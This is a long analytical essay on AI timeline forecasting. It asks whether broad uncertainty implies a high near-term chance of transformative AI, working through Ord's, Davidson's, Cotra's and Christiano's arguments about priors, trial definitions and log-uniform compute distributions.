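# Hidden assumptions in arguments from broad uncertainty to short AI timelines

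## What is the argument from broad uncertainty, and what would count as a hidden assumption?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Most concern either transformative AI (TAI), which changes the world on a civilisational scale, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters disagree widely about both. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

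The argument from broad uncertainty holds that because nobody knows when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, an honest forecast must spread its probability over a wide range of dates, and that such a forecast puts a substantial chance on the next ten years. Critics mostly accept that nobody knows, but they deny that the chance of early arrival follows from the width of the forecast. They think it comes from choices the forecaster made earlier, often without saying so.

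### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution assigns probabilities to the years in which a milestone might arrive. Its 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the years by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and its length is the usual measure of how wide a forecast is.

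Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a well-known proponent of short timelines, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 10th percentile is 2027, his median is 2030 and his 90th percentile is somewhere after 2050. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Such distributions are typically lopsided because arrival cannot happen in the past but can always take longer than expected. The curve therefore climbs quickly and then declines over decades, forming a long right tail.

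The part of a distribution that falls within the next ten years is its near-term probability, and that is the number in dispute.

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before taking some evidence into account. Seventy years of AI research without AGI is some evidence, but turning it into a probability that AGI arrives next year requires a prior. Some forecasters measure the distance to TAI in computation instead of years. Their unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes so many FLOP that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude.

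### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the broad-uncertainty argument looks like this:

1. Nobody has enough evidence to pin down when TAI will arrive.
2. A forecaster who lacks that evidence should spread probability over a wide range of years.
3. A wide spread puts substantial probability on the next ten years.
4. So the near-term probability is substantial, and people should prepare for early arrival.

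The Forethought essay is the clearest recent version of the argument, and Ord gives two reasons for the wide spread. The first is lasting disagreement among experts. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some well-informed peer sees the matter more clearly, yet between peers that happens about half the time. The second is that many experts, including Kokotajlo, have wide distributions themselves. Ord notes that in a set of leading estimates Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years long.

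Ord then gives his own forecast for TAI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals were not the ones people wanted it to have) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that threshold because he wants to know when plans must have produced results. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that TAI arrives within five years.

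He does not argue for short timelines. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't. But he also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be planning too heavily around short timelines, and he wants more of them to take on projects that need five or ten years.

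### What width leaves open

The trouble is premise 3, the step from width to the next ten years. As a piece of mathematics it is false.

Two forecasters can be equally uncertain by the usual measure, the distance between their 10th and 90th percentiles, and still differ tenfold in the probability they put on the next ten years. Suppose Forecaster A's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are 20, 50 and 120 years from now, with 3% on the first decade. Forecaster B's are 3, 20 and 103 years from now, with 30% on the first decade. Both intervals are exactly 100 years wide, so their widths give no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

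The tenfold gap also appears if width means the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th. A proponent could object that B is the more uncertain forecast by this measure, since its ratio is 34 and A's is only 6. Suppose instead that both forecasts have a ratio of about 33, as in Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years, and that both use a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time and has a long right tail. A median of 20 years then puts about 30% on the first decade, while a median of 130 years puts about 3% there.

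No forecast can express perfect ignorance either. A forecaster can't give every future year the same probability, because the years never end and the probabilities have to add up to 1. The forecaster has to cut the range off somewhere, and with equal probability for each year, the cut-off determines how likely the coming decade is. Its probability is 10% if the range covers the next 100 years and 0.1% if it covers the next 10,000.

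The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same problem in an argument for longer timelines. In the imagined dialogue of his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a character called Humbali tells him that since he might be wrong, he should spread his probabilities more evenly and so move his median later. (Yudkowsky admits in the dialogue that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050.) Yudkowsky responds with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away, perhaps on the grounds that our species has already gone at least that long without building AGI. This forecast is extremely wide, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Humbali retreats to a median of 30 years with a spread over the century and says this is about as uncertain as anybody could be, presenting his own forecast as if it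 were simply a lack of knowledge.

Anyone can make that mistake, whichever date they favour. A forecaster can be uncertain about the year AGI will arrive and still be very confident about whether it will come this decade.

Actual forecasts show the same thing as the invented ones. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results of a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated a 10% chance that TAI would arrive by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a median of about 2075 for the arrival of AGI.

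| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Chance within roughly a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 76% by January 2037 |
| Ord, in Forethought | TAI | 2038 | about 40% by 2036 |
| Cotra, in *Biological Anchors* | TAI | 2052 | 10% by 2031, as of 2020 |
| *Views on when AGI comes* | AGI | about 2075 | 3–10% in 10 to 15 years |

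Kokotajlo's 76% is the sum of the chances that Ord reads off Kokotajlo's curve for the current US presidential term and the two after it (28%, 35% and 13%). Ord's 40% is an interpolation between his 20% by 2031 and his 50% by 2038. Some of the spread between the forecasts comes from their different milestones, but it would be hard to call any of them narrow.

*Views on when AGI comes* gives the lowest of them, 3–10% for the next 10 to 15 years, and adds that the figure would be lower without an allowance for the chance that its author's model is wrong. Uncertainty did raise the near-term probability here, as the argument implies it should, but only to 3–10%.

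### What proponents can say back

A forecaster who says 3% should give reasons, because 97% confidence that the AI in question won't arrive within ten years can seem bold in a field that has repeatedly surprised people. But low probabilities are normal for inventions that nobody yet knows how to make. Few people would give a room-temperature superconductor a 30% chance of arriving this decade merely because its date is uncertain. If AI deserves a higher probability, the reasons have to be facts about AI, and the argument then rests on those facts rather than on uncertainty.

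A better reply starts from the disagreement among experts. Suppose someone cannot tell which forecaster is right and so averages their distributions, weighting each by how much they trust it. Ord suggests something close to this when he says that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the views that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil held in 2023. If Kokotajlo's current curve gets even a fifth of the weight, it contributes about 15 percentage points to the near-term probability (0.2 × 76%). The other forecasts cannot bring the total below that, because probabilities cannot be negative.

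This repairs premise 3 when the width comes from averaging over people, some of whom expect AI soon. The argument is respectable, but it now has to defend the choice of experts and the weight each one gets, because the result depends on both. If Kokotajlo's weight is a fiftieth instead of a fifth, his contribution drops to 1.5 percentage points. It then matters a great deal whether the experts reached their views independently.

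### The charges, and a test for them

If width doesn't settle the near-term probability, something else must, and critics have proposed six candidates:

- The unit of the prior. A forecaster who treats each past year as one failed attempt at AGI gets a lower near-term probability than one who treats each step up in computing as an attempt, because computing has grown so fast.
- Compute as the limiting input. Many models turn computing power into capability as if a shortage of computing were the main thing holding AI back, when the obstacle might be ideas or data.
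- Unrefuted scenarios. A detailed story of fast progress gains credence because nobody has disproved it, although nobody has disproved the slow stories either.
- Model shape. The equations in a forecasting model can bring the date forward almost regardless of the numbers that go in.
- Milestones. A forecaster picks a milestone that is easier to reach than the change readers care about, and the early date then stands for both.
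- The forecasters' community. Many of the people whom everyone consults took up the subject because they already expected AI soon.

The six criticisms come from different critics writing about different forecasts, and no single text makes all of them. One criticism can apply to a forecast when the others don't. Ord's essay, for example, contains no compute model, so criticisms of compute models don't apply to it.

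Every forecast rests on assumptions, so pointing one out is a weak criticism. Four questions identify which claims of a hidden assumption matter.

One test is whether changing the assumption moves the near-term probability enough to affect people's plans. A drop from 30% to 3% would, but a drop from 30% to 27% would not. Ord considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. On his numbers, it has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value and may well be worth writing. On Kokotajlo's curve, which has a median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would more likely than not come too late. If the probability were only 3% per decade, the author could ignore the risk.

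Here, a premise counts as disclosed if a reader of the forecast could find it and see that the result depends on it.

*Does it have independent support?* This means evidence that would persuade someone who did not already accept the early date.

It matters whether a hidden assumption makes the forecast earlier or later. If it makes the forecast later, a critic who finds it has found a flaw, but not a reason to think the forecast timeline is too short.

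An assumption is hidden, in the sense the critics need, if it substantially changes the near-term probability and is neither stated plainly nor supported separately. If it also raises that probability, the charge against short timelines holds. An assumption that the forecaster states openly but supports badly is a more ordinary weakness, and readers can discount it themselves.

The first case is Ord's own forecast, whose key premise is that the curve should climb early and then trail off. This matters a great deal, because a forecast with equally long tails but a later rise could put a tenth as much probability on the next decade. The premise isn't hidden, since Ord writes that "everyone should have a distribution that is roughly this shape". He supports it by pointing to the experts' curves, which do have that shape, so his support is only as good as the experts' reasons. Much of that support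 comes from forecasters who built explicit models, where the assumptions are harder to spot. Ord's curve is later than Kokotajlo's and far earlier than the one in *Views on when AGI comes*, so whether it leans early or late depends on the comparison.

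## Does the answer depend on counting years or counting compute?

People have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. A forecaster who starts from that record has to decide whether one attempt is a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or a step up in computing power. Critics suspect that this choice, called the trial definition, can produce short timelines on its own.

The most thorough treatment is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one update a year on how much research and computing went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. This person has never heard of chess programs or language models. Davidson asks what probability they should put on AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. He adds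 to the usual definition of AGI that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

### Sixty-four failed years

He starts from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the outset every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary earlier days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

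If each year is a trial, AGI had 64 trials between 1956 and 2020, all failures. With the two imaginary observations, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. So Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this forecast because of what it implies about 1956, though people discussing AI timelines have sometimes used it as a forecast from ignorance alone. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of trying and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have found those numbers absurd, even with no knowledge of AI. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate a lot, but it started much too high.

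The early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters little for the 2036 prediction, because after so many failures the rule gives about 20% whether a trial lasts a month or two years. Measuring trials in compute instead of time makes more difference.

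### How hard did AGI look in 1956?

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a number the forecaster has to choose and defend. He calls this number the first-trial probability, meaning the chance that the first trial succeeds. If it is 1/300, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, whereas Laplace started with one of each. Davidson calls this kind of forecast a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about research but none about how AI works.

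After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 / (1/p + n), where p is the first-trial probability. Multiplying out the chances of failure over the next m trials, as in the sunrise calculation, gives a short formula:

chance of success in the next m trials = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

With p = 1/2, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/81, or about 20%, the same as Laplace's rule gives. With p = 1/300, it is 16/379, or about 4%.

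| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI in ten years, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The author, not Davidson, calculated the figures for the ten years from the end of 2026, using the same formula with n = 70 and m = 10.

Because 1/p − 1 can't fall below zero, the formula can't give AGI by 2036 more than a 16/80, or 20%, chance, however easy AGI looked in 1956. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the maximum is 12.5%. Assuming more imaginary successes would raise these limits, because the forecaster would then learn less from each failure. A forecaster who counts calendar years from 1956 in this way has therefore ruled out a 30% chance for the next decade before looking at any AI system.

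People who expect AGI late face an equally awkward consequence. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, sixty-four failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Seventy years of failed attempts are weak evidence for someone who already expected the job to take centuries. Davidson concludes that a forecast much below 5% can't be based on the record of failure. Within this framework, it requires a prior belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

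He arrived at 1/300 by looking at comparable cases. A list of eleven ambitious technologies and scientific advances had a median completion time of 75 years, and from it he drew an optimistic estimate of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300. The conservative figure partly allows for the list containing only successes. About 1 in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society arrive so rarely that he thinks AGI's yearly chance should be below 1/130.

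None of these comparisons is close. Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested less favorable comparisons for AGI, including immortality, cheaply turning lead into gold, and human flight, which took from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers to achieve. He wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would imply, though immortality seems unlikely to raise the number.

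His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100. With calendar-year trials, going from the low end to the high end raises the result from 1.5% to 8.9%, a factor of six. Changing the trial definition moves his central estimates by less than that.

The number of imaginary successes and the starting date matter less here. The number of imaginary successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Two people, one with an ordinary coin and one with a badly bent coin, might both start at 50% for heads, but ten tails in a row should change the second person's estimate much more. Halving the number of imaginary successes lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%. Counting from 2000, when Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%.

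### From years to researchers and FLOP

Davidson then defines trials by research effort or compute instead of calendar years. For research effort, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. For compute, it is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run to date. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will need.

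That choice was restrained compared with counting every researcher-year as a trial, which gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 if the rest of Laplace's calculation stays the same. Davidson rejects that version because, with research growing exponentially, it concentrates most of the probability in a period of about twenty years.

His results for AGI by 2036 were:

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
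|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns use different first-trial probabilities and growth forecasts. The central estimate nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom because Davidson expected research and especially compute to grow quickly up to 2036, so many trials would fall within a few years.

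His benchmark for growth is ordinary research. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He sets the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast whether he counts researcher-years or calendar years. But AI was growing faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by about 11% a year over two decades, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half years' worth of typical research growth.

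On that scale there were about 160 failures before 2020 instead of 64, and about 40 trials were due by 2036 instead of 16. The formula gives 40 / (160 + 40 + 299), or 8%. The additional future trials raise the estimate more than the additional failures lower it, because the number of imaginary failures stays at 299. With Laplace's first-trial probability the two effects would cancel, and the answer would still be 20%.

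Converting compute to the same scale also requires assuming how many doublings of the largest training run are worth one doubling of all AI research so far. Open Philanthropy's published estimate is about five. It comes from an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total AI research roughly doubled.

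Davidson also had to guess future spending. Training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. He assumed the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive case, with the price of compute falling a hundredfold in both.

| What counts as a trial | Failures, 1956–2020 | Trials, 2020–2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
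| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | about 160 | about 40 | 8% |
| Compute, $100 million run | about 190 | about 36 | 7% |
| Compute, $100 billion run | about 190 | about 69 | 12% |

The author again calculated the trial counts, treating one year of typical research growth as one trial and using a first-trial probability of 1/300. The counts reproduce Davidson's percentages to within about one percentage point.

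Under conservative assumptions about spending, counting compute gives a slightly lower forecast than counting researcher-years. Compute has grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude since 1956 on Davidson's figures, so there is also a lot of past failure to count. The forecast also depends on how much compute is worth relative to research. If one doubling of research is worth ten doublings of compute and the largest run costs $100 million, the forecast is 4.4%, about the same as with calendar years. If a doubling of each is worth the same and the largest run costs $100 billion, it is 22%. So counting compute gives a high forecast only if compute matters a lot relative to research or spending keeps climbing steeply. Davidson returned to the balance between compute and research in a later model of AI takeoff.

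The two compute cases average about 9.5%, but his central estimate for compute is 15% because he averages this model with three other compute models. Those three use biological quantities, such as the computation in a human childhood and early adulthood (about 10^24 FLOP) or in all of animal evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). One of the three is a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude in a range the same probability.

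Two of these models also start the count at 10^21 FLOP, roughly what it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a count that starts at 10^21 includes only two and a half orders of magnitude of failure before 2020. About half of the eleven-point difference between 4% and 15% therefore comes from counting compute, and the rest comes from the biological comparisons and from disregarding most of the failures.

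### Weighing the units against each other

Davidson initially gives 30% weight each to models that count calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020, reducing the weight of any model that had implied AGI was likely by then.

The adjustment can be large when a model's first-trial probability is very high. In one of his examples, first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight. By 2020 the 1/10 version has only 7% of the weight, and the forecast for 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights were fixed.

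The adjustment hardly changes Davidson's main forecast. A plain weighted average of the central estimates, 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), already gives the 8% he reports. His low estimate of 1% gives compute no weight, puts 20% on impossibility and uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000. His high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, gives more weight to researcher-years and compute, and mostly starts the count late. He says he set the weights by intuition.

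Someone who distrusts compute altogether can split its weight between years and researchers, and the same plain average then gives about 5%. Moving all the weight from years and researchers to compute gives about 13%. The gap between 5% and 13% is a better measure of how much the trial definition affects the overall forecast than the gap between 4% and 15%, since few people would insist that AGI is certainly possible.

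Davidson also calculated that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, partly because five of the sixteen years would be gone and partly because there would be more failures to count. Nobody had built AGI by his definition by the end of 2025, so the lower figure is now the relevant one, at least if research and compute have grown about as fast as he assumed.

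### Is AI research a series of trials?

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, presents the framework as a sequence of trials. The obvious objection is that the chance of success in research, unlike in roulette, changes from one trial to the next. Nobody was going to stumble on AGI in 1957, because researchers had to invent many other things first, and each result made some later result easier to reach.

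Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He discusses the objection at greatest length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and his main defence is in the report's Appendix 12. There he proposes ignoring the trials and looking only at the curve they generate, which spreads probability over the total time, research or compute that AGI might need. The part of that curve between 2020 and 2036 depends mostly on how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much the failures should change that view, and how fast the inputs will grow. He expects people who agree on those three things to give forecasts for 2036 within a factor of two of each other, even if they draw the curve differently.

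He has some evidence for this from a version of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The chance of very early success disappears, as it should, and the probability moves into later decades, so making the model more realistic in this respect makes AGI by 2036 slightly more likely.

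But in that version nobody knows how many of the achievements are still missing in 2020, and there may be only one. A forecaster who claims to know the number can get a much lower probability. If two independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, and each gets Laplace's generous 50% first-trial probability, then each has about a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. The chance that both are completed by then is about 4%. With three missing, the chance of completing them all is below 1%.

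If the problems are independent, researchers who had solved 997 out of a thousand would have learned nothing about how hard the last three are. Real obstacles in AI are probably more closely related, since a method that removes one often helps with others. Still, the calculation is a coherent way to arrive at a very low near-term probability, and Open Philanthropy's report includes it in an appendix.

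Appendix 12 is a good answer to someone who objects only to the roulette wheel, but not to someone who thinks we can see what is missing, because Davidson's isolated forecaster has no access to that evidence. This restriction also excludes evidence that AI is improving quickly. Davidson calls the argument inconclusive and lists other curves that might behave differently.

### How much can the choice of unit explain?

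The charge that the report hides its assumptions is mostly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the report, and he begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that a mathematical paper should ideally make its assumptions and conclusions clear in the abstract and introduction, so that a reader who trusts the author's competence can stop there. In less ideal papers, he says, the key assumptions are scattered throughout.

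Davidson's report partly meets that standard, since its opening summary gives the results for each trial definition and the weight assigned to each. The compute row is less clear. According to a footnote, half the weight behind its 15% comes from a late start date, while the rows above it start in 1956. A reader who skips the footnote will think the unit matters more than it does.

Counting calendar years isn't neutral either, because it treats 1960 and 2026 as years of equal effort. Davidson shows why this is hard to defend by considering a count that starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since at least then. Seven thousand years of failure lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. Hardly anyone would accept this figure, because there was so little technological progress in a Bronze Age year. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic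 growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the chance rises to about 3%.

Anyone who accepts that correction has agreed to count effort instead of time, so it would be odd not to count effort after 1956 too. Researcher-years are the more natural measure of effort, and using them instead of calendar years doubles the forecast to 8%. Raising it to 15% requires further claims about compute and biology, which need their own support.

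Even so, the choice of unit can't explain the forecasts that worry the critics most. The highest figure in Davidson's table is 28%, and it requires compute trials, a high first-trial probability, aggressive growth and a late start date together. Ord's 40% and Kokotajlo's 76% cover roughly the same period but are for somewhat different milestones. Still, someone who knows only how much effort has gone into AI, and that it hasn't yet produced AGI, would struggle to reach either number in any of Davidson's units. To reach those numbers, a forecaster has to use evidence about what AI systems can do, or claim to know roughly how much compute AGI will take.

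## Why spread ignorance evenly over orders of magnitude of compute?

A forecaster who has no idea how much compute AGI will take might still name a floor and a ceiling. Suppose 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, is too little, and 10^43 FLOP would be enough. The usual next step is to adopt a log-uniform prior, as one of Davidson's compute models does. Here, that prior puts 5% probability on each of the twenty orders of magnitude in between.

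To turn this into dates, we need a growth rate for effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains about 5.6 orders of magnitude in ten years, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5.6/20, or 28%. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 10.3 orders of magnitude and the chance is 51%, so someone who claimed to know almost nothing would end up giving even odds of AGI within ten years. Both rates come from the argument over Cotra's forecast.

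If compute grows at a steady rate, it increases by the same number of orders of magnitude each year, so spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is the same as spreading it evenly over calendar years up to a cut-off. The cut-off is 36 years away at the slower growth rate and 19 at the faster one. Because the compute ceiling and the growth rate determine the cut-off, both need defending, as does the decision to spread the probability evenly.

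### Equally likely in which units?

The trouble with "equally likely" predates AI. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

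The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a simpler version. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have a side of half a metre or less? The same ignorance gives different answers depending on which measure of size you assume is evenly spread. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. A cube that small has a face of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all face areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

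Compute has the same problem in an extreme form because the range is so wide. You could spread the probability evenly over the number of FLOP that AGI requires, or over the reciprocal, the number of AGIs you could train per FLOP.

| Probability spread evenly over | AGI in ten years, 3.6-fold growth | AGI in ten years, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per AGI | less than 1 in 100 trillion | about 1 in 5 billion |
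| Orders of magnitude | 28% | 51% |
| AGIs per FLOP | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

The top row is an overconfident forecast, though a critic of short timelines might like it. Nine-tenths of the numbers between 10^23 and 10^43 lie in the last order of magnitude. With 3.6-fold growth, the forecaster would be 90% sure that AGI will arrive in a window of less than two years, beginning 34 years from now. The bottom row is overconfident too, but at the low end of the range.

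The log-uniform prior avoids this problem because it gives the same answer whether you count FLOP, FLOP squared or AGIs per FLOP. It also gives consistent answers in the cube factory example, provided the cubes have a minimum size. If sides run from ten centimetres to one metre, an even spread over orders of magnitude gives a 70% chance of a side of half a metre or less, whether you apply it to lengths, areas or volumes. This is a principled reason to think in orders of magnitude for anyone who wants a forecast that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of which quantity to measure.

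But the argument needs the range to have both a lower and an upper limit. Orders of magnitude go on forever, as future years do, but in both directions.

### From a ceiling to a probability

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation at least provides a soft upper bound on the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture can work at all. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

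Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he didn't expect the exact GPT design to produce TAI either, but thought a similar design was a strong contender. He thought that enough compute for a brute-force method, plus decades to find new ideas, did give a soft upper bound on timelines. He had made a similar case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he also agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard raised.

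A ceiling alone doesn't establish a near-term probability, though. It would hold whether AGI needed 10^24 or 10^42 FLOP. Two people argued about this gap in the comments under Karnofsky's reply. One was apparently Paul Christiano, a computer scientist and alignment researcher. According to *Biological Anchors*, he helped Cotra with her report and was engaged to her.

His critic asked what would change if rerunning evolution took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. Christiano replied that with forty orders of magnitude to cover instead of twenty, each would get about 2.5% instead of 5%. The critic found it wild to divide probability this way. He asked whether knowing a way to calculate something with Y times more computation implies a 50% chance of a related method that needs only √Y times more. Christiano endorsed the general schema. If 10^43 FLOP is enough and 10^23 is not, and you know nothing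 else, 10^33 is a reasonable guess at the median.

The critic's main objection was that programmers often make a method ten times faster but almost never ten billion times faster. Speedups that large come from a different class of algorithm, and the compute the old algorithm needed is a poor guide to how much the new one will need. Neural networks might level off and never reach AGI, and the compute evolution required would be no guide to when that would happen. On this view, knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations is no more useful than knowing that it takes 10^70.

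Christiano said that discovering a slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and reductions in compute like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine to him. He was thinking mostly of traditional problems, such as those on graphs, and said he had much less data for machine learning. He also argued that a log-uniform guess is a reasonable start for any number you know only to within a very large range, such as the mass of a random object in the universe.

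That second answer is better, but if the rule works equally well for the mass of a random object, then nothing about AI supports the even spread, and any specific knowledge about AI should override it. Christiano seems to accept this. He called 20% for the next four orders of magnitude a fine estimate if this is the only consideration you use, and added that nobody would ever do that. He also thought it was still better than most communities' estimates.

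He also allowed exceptions to the rule. For a number between 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), an even spread over orders of magnitude puts the median at about 2^(2^99). He would sooner guess 2^(2^50), which means spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude of the exponent. Doing the same between 10^23 and 10^43 would raise the ten-year figures from 28% and 51% to about 35% and 59%. The choice among scales that anyone would seriously defend here matters much less than the growth rate.

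In a separate discussion, Christiano summarized Cotra's whole forecast as about 5% per order of magnitude of compute, and disclosed that he was by then married to her. He wrote that her estimates based on neural networks cover a range similar to the one between the computation in a human lifetime and the computation in all of evolution, so it is easy to roughly approximate the forecast as a broad distribution with around 5% on each order of magnitude. He estimated that this meant a couple of percent a year at the time. It comes to 2.8% a year if compute grows 3.6-fold annually, and 5.1% if it grows 10.7-fold.

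Christiano thought the most plausible criticism of the 5% was that you can tell from looking at today's AI systems that they are not far from having transformative effects. He thought the next most plausible was the opposite, that you can tell they are probably not that close. Both criticisms replace the even spread with a judgement about actual systems.

### How firm is the ceiling?

The ceiling comes from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, so researchers who can design their search should need no more computation than it used. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt explain how Cotra estimated that amount. Animals have had neurons for about a billion years, or 10^16 seconds. About 10^21 animals were alive at any given time, and the average one performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, roughly as much as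 a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP, a hundred times less than the 10^43 in the exchange above. Cotra gave this evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast.

Her total includes only what happened inside nervous systems. Animals also needed a world to evolve in, so rerunning evolution would require simulating one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection and suggested the game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as possible yardsticks. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for either one for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. The blogger Meandering Moose instead estimated the compute needed to simulate every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied it by a million to cover the rest of nature, for a total of 10^60 FLOP.

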